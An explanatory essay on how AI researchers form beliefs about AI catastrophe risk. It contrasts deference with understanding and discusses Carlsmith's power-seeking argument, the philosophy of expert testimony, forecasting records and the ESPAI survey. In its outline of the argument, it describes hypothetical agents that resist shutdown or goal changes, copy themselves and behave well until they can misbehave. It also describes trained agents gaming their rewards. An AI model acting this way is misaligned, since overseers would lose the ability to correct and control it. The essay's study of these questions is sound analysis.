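# Deference and understanding in how researchers form beliefs about AI risk

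## What is the difference between deferring and understanding?

Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless. Many others find the idea far-fetched. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who estimates a 99% chance of such a catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the chance is effectively zero. A person's AI risk belief is their view of how likely such a catastrophe is, whether or not it worries them. The probability they give it is informally called p(doom).

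Hardly anyone can check every part of such a view alone, so people take some of it on trust. Philosophers have long studied what it means to believe something on another person's word. Since about 2017, writers in the effective altruism community, which has close ties to AI safety research, have also tried to track which of their own beliefs they hold this way.

Two researchers, Ruth and Omar, might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Ruth reached her estimate after spending several weeks on the argument and arguing with colleagues about its weak points. Omar works on image recognition and has never looked into the question. He says 10% because a colleague he respects says so. They would give the same answer on a survey, and Omar's may be just as accurate as Ruth's (when he is entitled to rely on his colleague is a separate question). They differ in how they could respond if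 someone challenged the number, and in what would lead them to abandon it. Seeing this difference requires some familiarity with the argument itself.

### The argument in outline

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument in six premises. The argument depends mostly on four ideas.

AI systems may come to pursue goals. Carlsmith means systems that make and carry out plans, using a model of the world good enough to represent what they would gain from having more power over it. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the game. Carlsmith expects developers to want the broader kind of system because planning is useful for so many tasks. The main objection is that developers may not need such systems. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, specialised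 systems have advantages of their own, and an economy might automate most of its work with tools. In Field's survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives". Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, so the figure is rough.

Many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, which is called instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates it with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it by staying in operation and having more resources, so it can have reason to seek both without being hostile. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats whether AI will hate humanity as the wrong question, but it adds that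 a capable system need not seek power at all.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the best-developed objection to this step. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, the fact that power is useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments fail to establish this much stronger claim. Tarsney defends instrumental convergence, but his conclusion is closer to Thorstad's than one might expect. He concludes that power does help with most goals, but that the claim may predict rather little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He makes an exception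 for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case that worries people.

Alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals we want them to have, may be hard. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad describes both cases but objects that these systems are very simple, whereas language models have a good grasp of what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad's objection somewhat weakens the cruder stories about runaway optimisers.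 But the refusal is weak evidence, since a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question may be a poor guide to what an agent does in the middle of a long task.

Finally, capable systems may be hard to stop. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An agent with bad objectives could copy itself, pay or persuade people to help it, and behave well until it could safely misbehave. But people do correct their mistakes. Early failures would probably be smaller and visible, and they would lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents cut the use of nuclear power in the United States. Carlsmith raises this objection himself and thinks such corrections could well be enough, though they might fail if capabilities rose too fast for anyone to learn from the early accidents. Of Field's respondents, 35% agreed with a blunter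 version of the objection: "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Unworried people differ in the same way as Ruth and Omar. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% may have Thorstad's bank robbery in mind, or may be deferring to a supervisor who dismisses the subject.

### Deference, impressions and two kinds of evidence

Deference means holding a view because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) opens with C. S. Lewis's remark that believing something on authority just means taking the word of someone you trust. Lewis thought people hold 99% of their beliefs this way.

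A person can learn from others without deferring to them. Suppose a colleague explains the bank-robbery objection to Omar, he sees the point, and he drops from 10% to 6%. He has not deferred, because he was persuaded by the reasoning. He would be deferring if he changed his estimate because his colleague holds the view. Deference also comes in degrees. In the discussion under Sam Clarke's 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, one commenter distinguished adopting another person's probability outright from shifting towards it. Either can lower an estimate as well as raise it, so someone at 30% who defers to a worried colleague at 10% becomes less worried.

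An independent impression is the view a person would hold based on the arguments and evidence, giving no weight to what others think. An all-things-considered belief is the view they hold after giving others' opinions some weight. If Ruth learns that most of the people she rates highly put the risk near 2%, her independent impression stays at 10% because she has heard no new argument, but her all-things-considered belief might fall to 5%. Omar has an all-things-considered belief of 10% but no real independent impression.

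Others have drawn the same distinction separately. According to *independent impression*, a topic entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis wrote of "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". In academic philosophy, *Six Roles for Inclination* examines the state of someone who accepts that the experts are probably right, but whose own contrary reasoning still seems right to them because they can't yet find the flaw in it. The distinction affects what an interview or survey measures. In the interviews with AI safety researchers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer asked people to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and to avoid deferring. A questionnaire that asks only for a probability will collect a mixture of impressions and all-things-considered beliefs that can't be separated afterwards.

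There is a similar distinction between first-order evidence, which bears on the question itself, and higher-order evidence, which bears on who is likely to judge it well. The agent with the bucket on its head and Thorstad's point about banks are first-order evidence, while the fact that an eminent researcher is worried is higher-order evidence. One remark can provide both. Someone who hears a respected engineer give technical reasons why dangerous systems are ten years off may believe that the reasons persuaded them. A commenter under Clarke's post thinks this is usually an illusion, and that the reasons are mostly an excuse to adopt the engineer's opinion. The commenter is guessing at how often this happens, but most people will recognise the experience.

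### What understanding consists of

If Omar memorised Ruth's argument word for word, he would have a correct account of it but still not understand it. The philosopher Alison Hills has proposed an account of what he would lack, in which understanding why something is so consists of six abilities that a person can have to a greater or lesser degree. For example, one claim is that an AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, and the explanation is that an agent can do nothing for its goal once it has stopped running. Someone who understands why the claim holds can do the following.

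1. Follow the explanation when someone else gives it. Omar could probably manage this over lunch.
2. Give the explanation in their own words. Ruth can do so without mentioning coffee.
3. Draw the conclusion from the explanation. If Ruth knew only that a stopped agent can't work on its goal, she could infer for herself that the agent has a reason to keep running.
4. Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case. When engineers plan to rewrite an agent's goal, Ruth can infer that the agent has a reason to resist that too. Tarsney's example is a system that wants as many paperclips as possible: if it came to want as few as possible, the world would probably end up with fewer.
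5. Work back from the conclusion to the right explanation. When a student asks why an agent would avoid shutdown, Ruth points to the usefulness of staying in operation, and doesn't reach for a survival instinct or a fear of death.
6. Work back to the right explanation in a similar case. If the student asks why an agent with a dull clerical task might want extra computing power, Ruth can say what the power would be for.

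The last three are the hardest to fake, because they call for the explanation and not just the sentence that states it.

Other philosophers have criticized the account. Hills holds that the explanation must be true, but one can understand why something is so without knowing why it is so. de Losada, in *Understanding Requires Knowledge*, argues that this second claim leads Hills to credit people with understanding they plainly lack. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, finds the parallel account of moral understanding too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. In AI, too, an engineer who has watched an agent cheat its way to a reward may grasp something that the list of abilities doesn't capture.

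The requirement of truth causes more trouble here, because researchers disagree about whether the explanation is true. If the strong form of instrumental convergence is false, then on Hills's terms nobody understands why it is true. For beliefs about AI risk, it makes more sense to ask whether a person grasps why the claim would be true well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and say what would refute it. By that measure, Thorstad understands instrumental convergence very well, though he rejects the version that the argument needs.

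### Most estimates are mixed

Ruth and Omar are both caricatures. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, describes a similar pair in his slides *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, one who understands every step from first principles and one who believes that AI safety matters because the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says so. Nanda calls both ridiculous. Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive draws on economics, computer hardware, international relations and much else, and he concludes that "We can never fully not defer".

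Carlsmith's estimate is useful to examine in parts because he briefly described the basis for each number. Each probability assumes that the premises above it hold, and all concern the period up to 2070. The labels in the last column are an interpretation of his comments.

| Premise | Probability | What the number rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can build capable, planning, strategically aware systems at a feasible cost | 65% | His own forecast, drawing on colleagues' investigations and expert opinion: largely trusted |
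| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | His own analysis of which tasks need planning: checked |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | The longest analysis in the report: checked |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | His reasoning about competition and caution among developers: checked |
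| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | A short judgement, after a longer discussion of how people might respond: checked in part |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | "I haven't thought about this one very much": barely examined |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

Carlsmith relies on other people most for the first premise. He doesn't argue for it in the report, but points to a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, public forecasts on the website Metaculus and a survey of experts, and then gives his own number. The probabilities of the other five premises multiply to about 8%, so the total is about 8% of whatever probability one gives the first. The total is below 1% if the first premise gets 10%, the lowest figure that Carlsmith doesn't call "weirdly confident", and about 8% if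 it is certain. Someone could therefore check every other premise carefully and still have an answer that varies tenfold with a number taken largely on trust. Carlsmith neither examined the premise in the last row closely nor cites anyone as having settled it, so a premise can also get a number without either understanding or deference.

Even the rows marked "checked" contain some higher-order evidence. Carlsmith notes that the people he talks to most about these issues are "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about them, and says he tried, hazily, to allow for this in all his probabilities. His probabilities are therefore all-things-considered beliefs, not pure independent impressions. If Omar's colleague got her 10% from Carlsmith's report, then Omar is deferring to her, she deferred to Carlsmith, and Carlsmith largely deferred to others on one premise.

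Clarke suggests that when people give an estimate, they also say what mixture of deference and their own understanding it rests on. In one of his model answers about when advanced AI will arrive, a person says they put their own figures into someone else's framework after half an hour's thought, and don't know whether they accept all of its assumptions. Many careful people hold such views in roughly this way.

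### Four ways to tell them apart

The simplest test is to ask for an explanation. Ruth can say why an agent that wants only paperclips would have a reason to avoid shutdown, and when a listener doesn't follow, she can explain it another way. Omar will say that people who have studied the matter are worried. The test can give the wrong answer when the person has heard the argument often. After a year of lunches with safety researchers, Omar could give a fluent account of instrumental convergence without ever asking himself whether it is right.

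A new case is harder to answer by reciting the argument. Suppose that an office assistant program's only goal is to book a flight by six o'clock. Does instrumental convergence give it a reason to resist shutdown at seven? Ruth should see that it doesn't, since staying on can no longer help the program meet its goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. But a quick thinker who has only ever deferred may work out the answer on the spot. The test shows what a person can do with the argument now, but their earlier 10% estimate may have rested on something else.

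Another test is to ask what would change the person's mind. Ruth might name a run of experiments in which capable agents with long-term goals consistently let people switch them off, or a method for reading a system's goals from its internal workings. Commenters under Clarke's post say a model has "gears" when its parts depend on facts about the world, so that the forecast would change if those facts did. Omar's forecast has one such part, his colleague's opinion. The test is limited because naming conditions is easy. People can list the experiments that would persuade them and then, when the results arrive, find a reason why these particular experiments don't count.

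The last test is to imagine that the source recants. If Omar's colleague lowered her estimate of the risk to 1% tomorrow, Omar would have no reason left to say 10%. Ruth would want to know why her colleague had changed her mind, and she might adjust her estimate a little before finding out, but she would still have her own reasons for it. The test works well for a belief with a single source but badly for one absorbed from many people. If Omar had picked up his 10% from a dozen colleagues, his estimate would barely change when one of them recanted. He would seem to understand the argument, even though he had checked no more of it than before.

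## When is it reasonable to take an expert's word about AI risk?

Omar says 10% because his colleague does. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how well he would have estimated the risk himself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could investigate any one of these, but not all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

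### Why trust can be more rational than checking

Hardwig thinks it can be reasonable for Omar to believe the 10% figure without good reasons of his own, if he has good reasons to believe that his colleague has them. This can be true even if Omar couldn't do her research, judge its quality or follow its results. If such trust were never reasonable, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, because each person could check a smaller share of it. Someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and badly tested beliefs.

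Experts depend on trust too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The teams then searched more than two million photographs for 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors couldn't say how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimenters couldn't have revised the theory in light of their result, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment.

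However, Hardwig points out that the case for a claim gets no stronger when Omar discovers that his colleague has evidence for it. If she relies on a friend, and the friend relies on a podcast, Omar's belief is well founded only if someone further along the chain worked through the evidence.

Hardwig also accepts that deference sometimes fails, and the problems he describes all arise for AI risk. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgement or admit to choosing on some basis other than reason. Nobody can rationally defer without some way of finding out who the experts are.

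A condition in one of the paper's footnotes matters even more for AI risk. Hardwig expects experts to do better than laypeople where long inquiry is both necessary and effective for answering the question. Long inquiry clearly works in particle physics, but it's much less clear that it works for estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. One could therefore accept Hardwig's whole argument and still doubt that anyone is an expert on p(doom).

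### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Suppose Omar's colleague does know more than he does. He still has to decide what to do with her opinion. On the pre-emption view, which Joseph Raz developed for political authority and Linda Zagzebski adapted to belief, her opinion replaces his own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. She knows she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law.

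Raz's argument for pre-emption is about error rates. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions about AI, Omar is right 60% of the time and his colleague 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 44% of questions, and she will be right in about 73% of those disagreements. If he always follows her, he will be right 80% of the time. If he follows his own judgement in a random quarter of their disagreements, he will be right only 75% of the time.

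That argument depends on the word "random." Lackey replies that Omar could follow his colleague except when he knows she is wrong, which would make him right more often than following her every time. To do that, he has to keep using his own evidence. And even if he ought to follow her every time, he could get the same result by treating her opinion as evidence strong enough to outweigh everything else he has. So the error rates don't require him to set his own reasons aside. Lackey concludes that an expert is an adviser, whose opinion a person should weigh along with the rest of the evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses.

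The two views differ most clearly when the adviser is confidently wrong. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient can reject the advice because he trusts his belief about the pills more than his belief that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey objects that this is just weighing evidence, since the advice wouldn't seem absurd to the patient if he had really set aside everything else he knew about pills.

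In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower version, in which an expert's judgement displaces only the layperson's reasons from within the expert's field. Grundmann also thinks that seeming absurd is a poor reason to reject a claim. For example, suppose someone adds 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and raises it evenly all the way round. Most people guess that the gap between the rope and the ground would be almost nothing, but it would be about 1.9 metres.

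Lackey's and Grundmann's views agree about one bad adviser on AI risk and disagree about another. The first tells Omar that there is a 50% chance of AI killing everyone by 2040, and a 30% chance that anyone will have built an AI capable of it by then. Omar can see that these numbers conflict without knowing anything about AI, so both views let him object. The second adviser is certain that there is no risk, because engineers can always switch a system off. Omar remembers a talk in which someone said that a system might first copy itself to other machines. Grundmann would have him set that reason aside because it comes from within the field, while Lackey would let him use it. Lackey's approach serves Omar better if the adviser has never considered copying, but Grundmann's serves him better if the adviser has a good answer and no time to give it.

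Lackey's view fits AI risk better because the argument for pre-emption depends on a known gap in reliability between the expert and the person deferring, and nobody knows the error rate of any expert on AI catastrophe. But her view helps Omar only to the extent that he has other evidence to weigh against his colleague's estimate. If he knows nothing about the subject, he'll end up adopting that estimate under either view.

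Relying on someone's word is also different from repeating it as an expert. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose competent colleague tells her in passing that a patient has pancreatic cancer, without giving the test results or any other reasons. Matilda then tells the patient flatly that he has it. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis, but thinks she shouldn't assert it as his doctor, since she couldn't answer his questions. Omar would be in the same position if a journalist asked him, as an AI researcher, about the chance of extinction. He may be entitled to believe it is 10%, but he should say where he got that figure.

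### Choosing between experts who disagree

If Omar asks around, he'll soon find another expert who says 0.1%. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between such experts, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Goldman is partly answering Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust as blind. A novice may not have the experts' reasons, but can still have grounds for thinking one reasons better than the other.

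Goldman separates claims a novice can check from claims only a specialist can. Much of the debate about AI risk is unusually easy to follow. Omar, for example, can understand both Russell's argument about the coffee and Thorstad's reply about the bank. But he can't tell whether current training methods give systems lasting goals, and much of the debate depends on that.

For claims of this kind, Goldman suggests watching how experts respond to each other's arguments. If one keeps rebutting the other's points and never gets an answer, that is some sign that the first has greater expertise. Carlsmith does well by this standard because he raises the objection that people would correct early failures and admits its force. So does Thorstad, who takes on the leading arguments for power-seeking in detail. A worried researcher who meets each objection with a more frightening scenario does badly, as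 does a sceptic who only dismisses the arguments as "science fiction". Goldman warns against being impressed by speed and polish, which a practised debater can have without knowing more.

Another expert's agreement is further evidence for a claim only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Followers who believe whatever their guru says add no evidence beyond the guru's word, and neither do members of a laboratory who all repeat their director's dismissal of AI risk.

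**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An equivalent of the nonprofit sponsor is harder to find in AI. An engineer at an AI company may own shares that would fall if the public thought its products dangerous. A safety researcher may depend on grants that funders would stop giving if they thought AI safe. Even a warning can serve a company's interests, since it advertises how powerful the product is. Omar therefore learns most from considering experts' motives when they speak against their own interests, as when an engineer with shares calls the company's systems dangerous.

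Ruth needs to worry less about motives, because she can examine an argument whoever makes it. Hardwig notes that this is why accusations of bias matter more to a layperson than to the expert's peers.

Bias can also come from ordinary mistakes in reasoning. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that under uncertainty their judgements are not significantly more likely to be true. This seems too strong as a general claim about experts, since astronomers predict eclipses and mechanics fix cars. But estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is much more like the uncertain judgements Mizrahi has in mind than like predicting an eclipse.

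A credential such as a degree or professional licence shows that established people in a field judged someone to have mastered its methods and basic facts. That judgement is useful when the field covers the question. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can train a neural network, but the examiners didn't test them on how governments respond to accidents. Yampolskiy and LeCun are both computer scientists, but their estimates of AI risk are at opposite extremes.

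### Who are the experts?

At least four groups have a claim to expertise on AI risk, and each knows a different part of the argument.

Machine learning researchers know how developers build systems and what the systems can do, which helps them judge Carlsmith's premise that capable, planning systems are feasible, and how hard it is to give them the right goals. Safety researchers have usually spent the most time on the whole argument, though many of them chose the work because they already found it convincing. Forecasters have practice at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, mostly for questions that resolve within a few years. Philosophers are good at noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow, as Thorstad did with arguments about power-seeking, but that skill isn't enough to predict how a trained system will behave.

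Which group a person defers to makes a large difference. Hadshar describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in a post with the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times that of the superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on short-run questions.

Goldman's definition of an expert helps explain why it is hard to tell who is an expert on AI catastrophe. In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can use them to answer new ones. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it. There are plenty of experts on AI catastrophe in the weaker sense, and there may be some in the strong sense, but Omar has no obvious way to identify the strong ones.

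In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if only experts in the field can recognise its experts. Most fields aren't like this. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Few people can judge a particle physicist, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics and anyone can see that reactors work. A field is an island when outsiders can't test its experts either directly or through a connected field. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples.

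AI risk isn't a complete island, because people can see for themselves whether an AI system writes working software, and engineers can test whether it cheats on its tasks. But neither check comes close to testing whether AI will permanently disempower humanity. AI risk seems to be what Nguyen calls a "cognitive swamp", a field that is nearly an island. Nguyen's example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders found it very hard to check what the specialists were doing.

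In such places people can mislead themselves without being lazy or dishonest. In one of Nguyen's cases, a man has strong intuitions that he can't explain. His friend Judith shares them and can explain them, so he concludes that she understands the matter more deeply. Suppose Omar's first instinct is that a machine cleverer than people would be dangerous. Worried experts will put this into words better than he could, and he'll trust them more for it. Someone whose instinct is that the whole idea is silly will come to trust sceptics in the same way. Each will then check the original instinct against the experts it led them to trust, and grow more confident.

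Listening to everyone equally may not avoid this. Nguyen discusses computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which doing so helped only when the more confident people were also more often right. That is a poor assumption for AI risk, where Yampolskiy and LeCun are both extremely confident and can't both be right.

A related problem is that people with different instincts won't trust the same credentials. Nguyen expects libertarians and progressives to agree on who counts as an economist but trust different economists. Similarly, worried and unworried people might agree that someone is an accomplished AI researcher but disagree about whether the accomplishments are relevant.

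Nguyen thinks that experts can still be useful on an island. He describes a student whose academic adviser, Scott, keeps producing arguments that the student wouldn't have thought of but, on reflection, finds better than his own. The student has good reason to think that Scott is the better judge, but he can see this only because he knows enough to recognise a better argument. Omar might therefore get more from a week spent on the basic arguments than from a week spent comparing reputations, because even without becoming an expert, he would be better at choosing one.

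### What past forecasts can show

Track records are the last of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, and he thinks they may be the best. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be one, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Someone who is repeatedly right about such predictions must know something that other people don't.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the predictions 421 people had made about AI in 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, generally five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction above 10%, so the review largely tested the predictions of people who were worried about AI.

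| Question | Level at the time of the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55%, or 71.7% after OpenAI's o3 model | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, problems from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday chores on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
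| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. They were almost exactly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. If worried people habitually exaggerated the pace of AI progress, most of the errors should have been overestimates. The forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Tripling a better starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. They greatly overestimated public concern.

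They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Epoch AI treats the 30% as an underestimate, and many forecasters wrongly expected that models wouldn't give non-experts meaningful help. But things with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so one case is weak evidence about anyone's judgement.

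This record is only weak evidence of how well forecasters can predict extinction. They could extrapolate benchmark results from past scores, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from. Epoch AI suspects the group did worse on real-world effects partly because good data on them was scarcer, and data on extinction is scarcer still.

Being right about capabilities also supports only part of the argument. A forecaster with a perfect record on AI progress might persuade Omar to treat Carlsmith's first premise as certain, but that would only raise Carlsmith's total to about 8%. Thorstad could accept every benchmark result in the table and keep his objection to the claim about power-seeking. People can accept the same results and disagree even about when advanced AI will arrive. Eli Lifland expects it soon and Ege Erdil doesn't, and according to Epoch AI, an important part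 of their disagreement is about how much benchmarks mean. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later.

Waiting for the outcome won't help much in deciding which expert to trust. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 0.1%. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, the first expert had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should then favour the second by only about 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would strongly favour the first expert, but too late to be of use.

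The superforecasters have long track records on short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics. Hadshar warns that there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to the distant future or to unprecedented events. Their lower estimates of the risk deserve some weight, because experience with probabilities is useful and they may be less prone to groupthink than people in the field. But neither they nor the AI experts have shown that they can forecast this kind of event.

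Short-run forecasts are more informative when they follow from an expert's reasons for being worried or unworried. If a sceptic thinks the risk is negligible because AI progress is about to stall, continued progress removes that reason. A worried expert might expect agents to resist shutdown more often as they become more capable, and would lose a reason for worry if careful tests showed the opposite. Omar could ask his colleague what her reasons lead her to expect over the next two years, and write down the answer.

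## How well do AI researchers know the arguments?

When Omar takes a colleague's 10% estimate on trust, he assumes that somebody has worked through the argument behind it. Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how many have, but they mostly measure familiarity, meaning how well respondents say they know a concept or argument. Familiarity is weaker than understanding, since Omar could honestly report that he knows what instrumental convergence is after hearing about it at lunch. Most of the detailed evidence is also a few years old, and researchers may know more now.

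### The largest survey to ask about extinction

The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group's *FAQ* on the survey's methods listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives a full account of the 2022 and 2023 waves.

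For the 2023 wave, they looked up everyone who had published the year before in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal). They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's feelings about risk wouldn't affect whether they took part. It offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work.

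AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the results of a survey in which every respondent got a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent later got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

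| Outcome | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the middle half of the answers to the general extinction question spanned 19 percentage points. The median was 5%, but the answers varied too widely for most people to call it a consensus.

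One pattern in the table suggests that many of these estimates were rough. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher estimates on average. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. The most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control brought to mind a scenario that the general question didn't. Someone who had already thought through the routes to catastrophe would have counted that scenario either way, so at least some respondents seem to have formed their estimates while filling in the survey.

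### How much thought respondents had given it

AI Impacts also asked how much people had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Each of the five answers came with an example of what someone who chose it might say.

Grace and colleagues report only that 10.3% chose "a great deal", that 1,113 people chose one of the top two answers and that 621 chose one of the bottom two. If about 2,700 people answered, as they did for the question on long-run effects, the other shares follow by subtraction.

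| Answer | Example given | Approximate share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." | 23%, together with "a little" |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" | (included above) |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" | 36% |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" | 31% |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" | 10% |

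Respondents who answered "a lot" came closest to claiming an independent impression. By these figures, about four in ten claimed at least "a lot", though people tend to overestimate how independent their views are.

On the extinction questions, the people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. The people who had thought little or very little gave 5%, the same as respondents as a whole. (Whether thinking about the subject raises people's estimates, or worried people think about it more, is a separate question.)

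Grace and colleagues also report a far bigger gap, but it is unreliable. According to one of their tables, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little or very little. But another table gives a median of 5% on the same question for both people who had thought more and people who had thought less, which is impossible if 71% of the first group answered above 10%. The two percentages would also amount to about 1,000 people, when only about 1,030 respondents in total gave 10% or more. That leaves almost nobody among the hundreds who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. There must be a mistake somewhere, and because the group sizes come from the table with the 71%, the shares above are approximate at best.

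Some critics charge that worried researchers were more likely to take the survey and so pushed up the result. AI Impacts responds by citing the 5% median among people who had barely thought about the subject. This is good evidence against the charge, because someone who can't remember thinking about a topic is unlikely to have taken a survey to promote it, and the median stays the same when everyone with more interest is left out.

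But the same fact is a problem for anyone who quotes the 5% as the considered judgement of experts. Perhaps a quarter of respondents gave a probability for something that had come up in conversation a few times at most. They can't have based their estimates on working through anything like Carlsmith's six premises. They may have relied on colleagues' opinions, the news, or a feeling that 5% is a sensible answer for a remote but very serious danger. ESPAI didn't include a question about this. The same is true of respondents who said 0% or 1% after as little thought.

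Knowing a great deal about AI research doesn't seem to make people much more or less worried about AI risk. Of all respondents, 58% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 56% of those with 10,000 or more citations. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among those with twenty years or more in their current field.

### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of ESPAI's questions reflect the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk. He cited questions in which respondents must assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

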